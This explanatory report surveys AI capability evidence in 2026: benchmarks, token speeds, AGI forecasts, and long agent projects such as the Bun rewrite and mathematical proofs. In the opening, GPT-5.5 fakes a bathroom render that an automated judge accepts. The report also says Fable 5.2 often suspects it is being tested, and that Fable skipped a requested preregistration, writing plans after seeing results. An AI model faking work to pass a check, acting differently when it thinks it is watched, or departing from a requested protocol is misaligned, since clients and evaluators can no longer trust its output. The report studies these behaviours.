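AI reviewers aren't yet good at catching such mistakes. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's submissions, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the malformed 3D model. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can be used to compare them.

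Neither test covers a whole job. GDPval states each task in full and excludes work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge or on communication with others. A model did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it less context. The freelance projects exclude tutoring, teamwork and anything else that requires talking to the client. A system could score perfectly on both tests and still be unable to find out what a client wants.

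### Choosing and judging experiments

Research is a harder case because the right answer doesn't exist yet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering but fell short on the research, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question.

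*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure one part of what they lacked. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it fixes the problem and tests only design and interpretation. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it on one high-end Nvidia chip, and the model reads the report and proposes the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or five days, whichever comes first.

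Twenty-four human researchers worked under the same conditions, at least two on each of the eight problems, and the best human attempt on each problem set the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = chip hours the best expert needed / chip hours the model needed

A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, while a human run cost $9,123, presumably mostly for salaries.

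On these problems, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than strong human researchers. But the problems were unusual in giving a quick and reliable score after each attempt. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from the model, and the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four problems. The experts had also worked with the scores, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with experts who lacked them.

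The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real or due to chance. The strongest human researchers first repeated an experiment to see how much its score varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human solutions did either, so the result isn't proof that AI can't invent. A forty-hour task on a single chip with a clear target favours combining known methods, and the test doesn't show what models or people would invent with more freedom. It also doesn't measure the ability to judge which problems are worth solving.

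### When the work involves hands

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether AI advice could make up for missing laboratory skills. In a randomized trial, 153 novices attempted a series of biology procedures, some with help from language models and the others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core series, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

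The trial used models from mid-2025, so it didn't measure how much the models of late 2026 would help. It also tested people working with advice, not a model operating a robot. But it shows why a high score on written biology questions is weak evidence of laboratory ability. A novice may have the correct instructions and still contaminate the sample, and a model that can't see the bench has to rely on the novice's description of what went wrong.

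### Jaggedness and reliability

Mollick tested whether Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He concluded in One Useful Thing that it "almost" was, and called it "Jagged AGI". From one request, Fable worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions for doing so, and wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and designed a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, using public records from 201 local governments. Mollick, who evaluates business plans for a living, would have been impressed to see this from a team of his MBA students. He stopped the test at that stage, so it did not show whether Fable could run the business.

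Mollick also asked for original research. Fable chose a good question, whether cheaper company registration leads to more new firms, found data from Colorado and Britain, and wrote the paper. The paper estimated that registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought it was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to the methods before seeing the results. Fable didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after earlier results had come in. Nobody has checked the findings in full.

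These weaknesses are hard to predict from a jagged system's strengths, so an employer has to test each part of the job separately. We tend to assume that anyone who can choose a clever natural experiment can also see that 182 pages is too long, because a person who can do the first can nearly always do the second.

A system can also be unreliable on a task that it often does well. Suppose two agents each average 80% on the same 100 tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 80, so its owner soon learns which tasks to give it and doesn't have to check everything it does. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task, so it gets any given task right five times in a row only 33% of the time, and someone has to check all of its work.

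Rabanser and colleagues (February 2026) proposed twelve measures of reliability. The measures cover whether an agent gives consistent results when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in the instructions or surroundings, whether its owner can predict when it will fail, and how much damage its failures do. The team found that recent gains in ability had improved reliability only slightly. Every model they tested predates the sharp rise in Remote Labor Index scores during 2026, and that index records only whether one attempt succeeded.

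Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, quotes Anthropic as saying that none of its other recent models expresses suspicion of being tested as often as Fable 5.2 does. This makes it harder to infer from tests how reliable the model will be in ordinary use.

### Can present methods close the gaps?

Amodei expects AI systems to become able to do experts' jobs, mainly because of the record of scaling laws. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which fits his view well. He also argues that AI speeds up work on its successors, and there is some evidence for this. According to Denar.mk, the independent testing group METR estimated that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of the company's AI progress, but with much uncertainty.

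How quickly judgement is improving depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, doubled only every 14.6 months. A model that reaches a known standard sooner saves money but doesn't necessarily produce better final work.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching and acting in the world, and that a system needs an internal model of the world to plan.

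The best reply to LeCun so far comes from robotics. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Astra 29.8%. Anthropic ran the test itself, and simulated objects don't slip or break quite like real ones. The result still counts against the strongest version of LeCun's claim, because a general language model has learned something useful about how to move objects.

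LeCun has also argued in lectures that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of sending an answer irretrievably wrong, a 5,000-token answer comes out right less than 1% of the time (0.999^5,000). Modern agents write far more than that and often succeed because they can correct their errors, which the calculation leaves out. An agent that fixes nine out of ten of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.01% per token, and gets the same answer right about 61% of the time.

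Much depends on whether the system notices its own mistakes. In programming, a failed test reveals an error, but there was no such signal that Mollick's paper was too long or that Astra's "finding" came from its own settings. If developers can train models to recognize such faults, the gaps may close as Amodei expects. If recognizing them requires feedback that only experienced people can give, progress will be slower outside mathematics and code. The experiment with hidden scores gives some support to the optimistic view. Opus 5.0 and the much weaker Opus 4.5 both lost roughly half of their multiplier, so the newer model's advantage did not depend on seeing the score.

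Marcus's main objection, which he has argued for decades, is that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples but become unreliable on less familiar ones, and that they need to be combined with explicit, rule-based programs. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this by putting a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, where it must work out the rules and the goal. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person.

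That is strong evidence against the view that these systems can only repeat what they have seen. It is weaker evidence that they can do a job, where the goal may be unclear and the consequences may take months to appear. The test's organizers warn against treating a top score as proof of AGI. Marcus can also point out that agents which write and run code already combine a neural network with rule-based programs. If that combination succeeds, both sides could claim to have been partly right.

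### When forecasters expect AGI

Published forecasts range from the next year or two to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters define AGI differently. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two questions, one with a more demanding definition than the other. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and people with an excellent record of forecasting world events in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The AI Futures Model, from Kokotajlo's group, forecasts superintelligence. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated its result using the trend from TasteVal.

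| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | A system above Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, with the speed and copies he describes | Possibly one to two years, possibly considerably longer |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system that passes a text conversation test, two written tests and an old video game | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Model | Superintelligence | Mid-2030, or late 2028 with the TasteVal trend |
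| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system that passes a long conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

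The Institute's definition is demanding because the date of AGI depends on the last occupation in which AI meets the standard. A system could outperform nearly all lawyers, programmers and designers and still not qualify because it was a mediocre head teacher. The Institute's dates also apply only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

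Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. Superintelligence requires more than the Institute's version of AGI, yet the AI Futures Model predicts it almost twenty years earlier, so the two forecasts must also differ on how fast AI will improve. Jaffe and Sherburn describe their recalculation as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that progress on eight small problems carries over to research at the leading companies. The Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

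## How fast does an AI system think compared with a person?

By a common estimate of human thinking speed, the leading models of late 2026 normally write four to eight times as fast as a person thinks, and one special service reaches about ninety times. These multiples don't show how soon a model will finish a task, because it may write thirty times as much as a person would think while working out an answer.

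### Why a model writes one token at a time

A model first reads its input, a stage that engineers call prefill. All of this text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. They save the intermediate results in memory (the "KV cache") so that the model doesn't have to work through the whole text again for every token it writes.

Writing the answer, or decoding, is slower because the model can't produce the tenth token until it has produced the ninth. For each new token, the chips also have to fetch the weights and the saved results from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

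Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Each token uses only a small part of them, but a rack serving a hundred or more users has to read nearly all of them to produce each user's next token. If nothing else took any time, each user would get about 1,150 tokens a second.

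Real racks are much slower. By fitting its calculation to 111 test runs of a closely related model, Epoch AI estimated that the memory ran at about 30% of its advertised speed and that each step had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, partly because the chips have to exchange results. The time per token therefore rises to 7.9 milliseconds (0.87 / 0.3 + 5), or 127 tokens a second. A company can spread the model over more chips so that each reads fewer weights, but the chips then have more results to exchange.

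Speculative decoding, the drafting method in the faulty question from Humanity's Last Exam, saves time because the main model can check several drafted tokens in one pass, much as it processes input. With the best current software, it roughly triples decoding speed.

### Why sharing the chips slows each user

A rack can generate the next token for hundreds of users in one pass through the model's weights. Epoch AI's formulas give the following speeds for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, not accounting for real-world delays or speculative decoding.

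| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for all users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 |
| 400 | 935 | 374,000 |
| 869 | 767 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 333 | 667,000 |

Going from 100 users to 869 reduces each user's speed by about 30% but raises their combined speed sixfold. Up to 869 users, the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time, waiting for data from memory. Beyond that, they are fully busy, so adding users slows everyone down without raising the combined speed.

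The speed of an ordinary service is therefore partly a commercial choice. A company could make the service faster for each customer by serving fewer customers at once from each rack, but the rack would then run fewer copies. Epoch AI treated 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable, and several leading services ran close to that speed.

Long inputs make it harder for users to share a rack, because each user needs more saved results and more arithmetic on them. With 25,000 tokens of input, a rack reaches its maximum total output at 130 users instead of 869. An agent several hours into a project, with a long record of its work, costs more to run at a given speed than one that has just started.

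### What speeds are on sale

In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI measured about 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, has recorded 54 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting and 71 on another occasion. Differences of that size are normal, since speed depends on how the company running the model sets up its chips and how busy they are.

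Customers can pay for faster output. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast, with no change in its abilities. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers the same gain for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, it charged up to six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, fast mode costs twice the standard price, at $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens (TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

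Speed could become more expensive again. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. A company that can't serve all its customers has good reason to use its hardware to serve more of them rather than to serve each one faster.

Specialized chips give a much larger gain. Cerebras builds a chip the size of a dinner plate, with memory on the chip. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, lists that memory's speed as 21,000 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B200. But the Cerebras chip holds only 44 gigabytes, while the B200 holds 192. Kimi's weights alone would fill twelve Cerebras chips, which would cost $24–36 million at Dean's estimate of $2–3 million each.

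OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times its standard speed. Only selected customers could use this mode at first. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, calls this five times the speed of Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies about 150 tokens a second for Opus 4.8. Er works for Cerebras but takes the rival models' speeds from Artificial Analysis.

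Some smaller models are faster still. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a cut-down programming model that also runs on Cerebras chips, generates more than 1,000 tokens a second (Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras*). Mercury 2 was the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* in July, at 939 tokens a second. Its maker, Inception Labs, has it refine many tokens together instead of writing strictly word by word. Neither model was among the most capable, so their speeds don't show how fast an expert-level system could run. Ultrafast is better evidence because it applies to what was then OpenAI's most capable public model.

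### How fast a person thinks

To compare models with people, Epoch AI assumed in 2025 that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute. That is about 8.4 tokens a second, or about 240,000 in an eight-hour day. At that rate, the "10 to 100 times human speed" in Amodei's definition means roughly 80 to 800 tokens a second.

| Service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
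| GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 30–60 | 4–7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 54–71 | 6–8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | About 150 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 89 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 | Over 118 |

Ordinary services are just below Amodei's range, fast modes are inside it, and Ultrafast is near the top. If his figure refers only to how fast a model writes, some companies could already buy that speed in 2026, though without the Nobel-level ability or the millions of copies he also describes.

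The figure for human thinking speed is uncertain because nobody can count the words in a thought, and much thinking, such as imagining how a machine part will turn, hardly uses words. Compared with a person who types 40 words a minute, Astra at 71 tokens a second is 80 times as fast, rather than eight times.

Writers also use different baselines for human thinking speed. Dean forecasts that by late 2027 a leading company will run superintelligent AI at "50x human thinking speed (500 words per second)", which implies that people think at 600 words a minute. On Epoch AI's baseline, 500 words a second is 79 times human speed. However, Dean's detailed table gives 430 tokens, or about 320 words, a second for that period. That is 51 times Epoch AI's baseline, so his multiple of 50 fits the table better than the 500 words.

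Ultrafast exceeded those 430 tokens a second more than a year early. But Dean's figure is an average over 600,000 copies of a far more capable system, while OpenAI offered Ultrafast to only a small group of customers.

Models have a much larger speed advantage over people in reading than in writing. In Epoch AI's idealized calculation, the rack needs about a millisecond of computing to process 8,000 tokens, which would take a person 16 minutes to read at 380 words a minute. Even if a busy service takes a few seconds to start replying, the model reads the text hundreds of times faster than the person. This advantage helps a lawyer far more in finding one clause in a thousand pages than in drafting a long contract.

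### Why a fast model can finish after a person

Epoch AI looked at how many tokens models use on METR's software tasks, which skilled people have also been timed on. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. A person thinks about 30,000 tokens' worth of words in that time. The model may write out steps that an experienced programmer would skip, or spend a long time on an approach that fails.

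One can put both differences into a single formula:

task speed-up = (model's tokens per second / person's tokens per second) × (person's tokens / model's tokens)

At 80 tokens a second, a model writes 9.5 times as fast as a person thinks. If it needs 100,000 tokens for work that takes a person an hour, it finishes in 21 minutes, about three times as fast. If it needs a million tokens, it takes three and a half hours, or three and a half times as long as the person.

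This assumes that the model writes every token in sequence. It would finish sooner if many of the tokens were in program files that it read rather than wrote. Epoch AI also notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, so for translation the same calculation gives a much larger speed-up.

An employer may still prefer the slow model because it costs less. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's tokens for the hour's work cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 in that time. Someone with a hundred small bugs to fix by Monday may not mind that each takes three hours if copies of the model can fix them at the same time.

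Waiting between steps further weakens the link between token speed and task speed. Anthropic's fast mode mainly speeds up writing rather than shortening the delay before the first token. A hypothetical agent that writes 60,000 tokens in 300 short replies, at 60 tokens a second and with a 2.5-second wait before each reply, would spend about 17 minutes writing and 12.5 minutes waiting. Writing 2.5 times as fast would cut the whole job from about 29 minutes to 19, a speedup of only about 1.5 times.

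OpenAI's researchers describe a similar pattern with Ultrafast. They used to start a batch of experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning, but now they see this becoming several rounds within a working day. This speedup is probably well short of the 14-fold increase in writing speed, because the experiments also take time to run.

### What a week's work in ten minutes would require

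A forty-hour week at GPT-5's rates comes to between 4 million and 40 million tokens. A single instance would have to write about 6,700 to 67,000 tokens a second to produce that many in ten minutes, which is 9 to 89 times the speed of Ultrafast.

| Tokens per second | Time for 4 million tokens | Time for 40 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 71 (Astra, standard) | 16 hours | 6.5 days |
| 150 (Opus 4.8, fast mode) | 7.4 hours | 3.1 days |
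| 750 (Sol, Ultrafast) | 1.5 hours | 15 hours |
| 6,700 | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| 67,000 | 1 minute | 10 minutes |

Even the slowest combination in the table takes slightly less than a calendar week because the model works through the night. At Fable 5.2's prices, the output tokens would cost $160 to $1,600 at standard speed, or twice as much in fast mode. Doing "weeks in minutes" would require even higher speeds, with three weeks' work in ten minutes needing 20,000 to 200,000 tokens a second.

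These estimates make the questionable assumption that a forty-hour project needs forty times as many tokens as a one-hour task. It may need more because the agent has to reread its notes and fix early mistakes, or fewer because people spend part of a long project remembering each morning where they left off.

The token counts are also from 2025 and describe only GPT-5, whose rates come to 0.8 to 8 million tokens in an eight-hour day. Newer figures from Epoch AI are of the same order. It reports that Apple allows some software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, and estimates that the average Meta employee uses about 1 million a day. But these figures aren't strictly comparable with GPT-5's, because they count what people use while working with AI, not what an AI would need to do a person's work alone.

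### Fewer tokens, faster chips or more instances

A model that needs fewer tokens finishes sooner on the same chips. A tenfold reduction would cut the week's work to between 0.4 and 4 million tokens, which Ultrafast could generate in nine minutes to an hour and a half.

There are signs that agents are starting to use fewer tokens. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis found that Astra used fewer than any other agent in its test of coding agents. OpenAI estimated in a simulation that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while GPT-5.6 Sol takes 75 and scores lower. Cutting the time to a tenth would take about four such improvements in a row. These are times rather than token counts, so part of the gain may come from something other than using fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis now publishes the time models spend writing on each task separately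 from their token speed, which makes such comparisons easier, but it doesn't give the time a person would need.

Saving tokens helps only if the result is still good. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes Altman calling OpenAI's November models "very token-efficient". According to the same review, Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. If an agent takes ten minutes to write a report and someone has to send it back twice, the job takes at least half an hour.

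Faster chips would help with every kind of task. Cerebras and the start-up Gimlet Labs plan a service that combines Cerebras chips with ordinary ones and reaches up to 3,000 tokens a second (Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud*). At that speed, the week's work would take between 22 minutes and 3.7 hours. But that speed is a target, and a large model may run well below it. Dean calculates that a very large model could run at about 1,350 tokens a second on ten chips of a kind he expects in 2027, if the connections between the chips are fast enough. That is still a fifth of the speed needed for the easier version of the week.

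Several instances can also share the work. Ten of them at Ultrafast speed could write 4 million tokens in nine minutes, and 89 could write 40 million in ten, if the project split into equal parts that needed no coordination. Programmers already do something like this. An engineer who used up Apple's whole allowance in eight hours would need about four instances of Opus 4.7 writing continuously. But few projects divide this way, because somebody has to settle the design before others can build to it, then test the parts together. If a fifth of the 4 million tokens had to be written in sequence, that fifth alone would take 18 minutes at Ultrafast speed, however many instances shared the rest.

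## Has AI done weeks of human work in minutes?

The best-documented AI projects of 2026 took days or weeks to do work that would have taken people months or years. None did weeks of human work in minutes, though one stage of one project came close. People who say AI already works that fast often cite the time horizons that METR, an independent testing group, publishes for each model, but these are easy to mistake for running times.

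### What a time horizon of 16 hours means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert 16 hours. The agent itself may take twenty minutes or two days.

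To estimate it, METR first times people with relevant expertise on a large set of software tasks. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the result is one half.

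The horizon is much shorter for work that must be reliable. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and b = 1, a round number for illustration, the model succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons, but headlines usually give the 50% figure.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
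| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on an updated set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

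METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 update put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In the table, the horizon doubled about eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, or once every four and a half months. If that pace continued, the 50% horizon would reach 160 hours, roughly a working month, around the middle of 2027.

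METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR can locate the 50% point only if it has enough tasks that a model fails about half the time. If the longest ten tasks each take a person 12 hours and b = 1, a model that solves six of them has an estimated horizon of 18 hours. Solving seven would make it 28 hours, and solving eight would make it 48, so one lucky run can add 20 hours to the estimate. METR also considered its June result for GPT-5.6 Sol not robust, and it had added no newer model by early September.

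The tasks are all software engineering or research, and METR warns that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task. A 16-hour horizon in software is therefore very weak evidence of how well AI can do legal work.

People also misread a figure from Anthropic. In one of its tests, a model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make that code run faster. Claude's version ran about 52 times as fast as the original, so training that took 52 minutes would take about a minute. This figure depends on how slow the original code was, but not on how long Claude spent improving it.

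To find out how quickly AI finishes large pieces of work, one has to look at projects for which somebody recorded the elapsed time.

### Rewriting half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025.

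The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main stage of the rewrite, in which Sumner ran four groups of 16 Claude instances, each group with its own working copy of the code. Each change went through two hostile reviews before an instance could save it. The 64 instances rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, but none of the result would compile, meaning the computer couldn't yet turn it into a working program. Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors.

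*The Rustification of Bun* reports that the whole job took 11 days, used about 50 workflows, produced more than a million lines of new Rust code and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. The rewriting itself took less than a fifth of that time, and most of the rest presumably went on preparation, testing and repairs.

Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a full year, during which it could not have fixed bugs or added features. If he is right, the project went about 33 times as fast in calendar time. For comparison, doing three weeks' work in ten minutes would be about 3,000 times as fast.

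Counting labour instead gives a different comparison. Suppose the team had three engineers who each worked 230 days, for a total of 690 working days. Over the 11 days, Claude then averaged one person's working week about every two hours. At its fastest, it produced about 1,300 lines a minute. The team would have averaged about 1,450 lines per person per day, so ten minutes at Claude's top speed would produce as much code as one engineer would in nine days. None of these projects came closer to "weeks in minutes", but this speed required many instances working at once and applied to drafting code, not finishing it.

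Sumner made the one-year estimate himself, and he works for the company that sells Claude. But 1,450 lines a day is fast for a person, even when translating existing code, so a human team might well have taken longer than he estimated.

There is outside evidence that the new version works. Sumner says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to the Rust version on 17 June and hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than any public release, which supports Sumner's claim.

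### A C compiler for $20,000

Sumner's agents had an existing program to copy. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 project that started from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted one that could compile Linux, one of the largest programs written in the language C. Sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for about two weeks. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $10 each on average. The compiler can build Linux for three families of processor.

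Carlini did not actively direct the agents while they worked, but he had built their environment, including the tests and feedback. The finished compiler also has limitations that he couldn't get the agents to fix, such as the lack of a component for 16-bit code, according to the blogger sahilds1 (2026), in *Link*.

The human time is harder to estimate than for Bun. One programmer finishing 50 lines a day would take about nine years to write 100,000 lines, but a good engineer might write a shorter compiler. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison reports that Lattner thought it resembled a competent textbook implementation and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. Such a team would probably need at least months. So the agents saved a lot of time, but on a kind of program that many people have already written and described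 in textbooks.

In both projects the agents could check their work without asking anyone, since a compiler either builds Linux or it doesn't.

### Known proofs and open problems

Mathematical proofs can be checked even more strictly. Mathematicians write out every step in Lean, a programming language, so that a small program called the kernel can verify the proof. Writing a known proof this way, called formalizing it, is slow because papers leave out many steps that experts consider obvious.

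Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages. Anthropic notes that in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year community effort to formalize the theorem, but a team of Claude agents produced the first complete version in August 2026, after 11 days. The people involved occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but according to Anthropic they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean code beyond the one line that states the theorem.

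The human effort had been going for around two years, so this looks like an even greater speed-up than the Bun port. However, the people involved were volunteers with other jobs, so their pace was easier to beat, and Claude could build on the mathematics and Lean code that people had already written.

Unsolved problems are a better test of original work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that tracks such problems, picked ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

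Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of up to $300 and a limit of 72 hours. The model can delegate work to further agents, use mathematical software and consult 476,000 papers stored offline. It gets no human help and has no internet access, so it can't look up a new solution.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. A mathematician might have spent months on either of them, so solving one within three days saves a lot of time. But counting the 66 failures, Astra would have needed about 100 days of running time and $10,000 for each problem it solved if every attempt had used its full allowance. An institution with enough hardware could run all 68 attempts at once and finish in three days.

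A cost estimate that counts only successes is much lower. In August OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results from an unreleased version of Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total. That is about $200 per result, a fiftieth of the upper estimate for the Erdős set. The problems may have been easier. The announcement may also have left out the cost of any problems the model failed to solve. The $2,000 doesn't include the time people spent working with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

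By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems. Many of those solutions came from an OpenAI release that month, which contained over 700 proofs. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs and warned that the rest could contain errors. The release shows that AI could do more in autumn 2026 than Astra's score in the Epoch AI test indicated, but it wasn't a test of speed, because OpenAI didn't have to stay within the Epoch AI test's limits of $300 and 72 hours.

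### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The October release also included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros, the points where it equals zero, govern how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis only requires the real parts to stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford never expected to see even this weaker version proved in his lifetime, and he told Hindustan Times'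 *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

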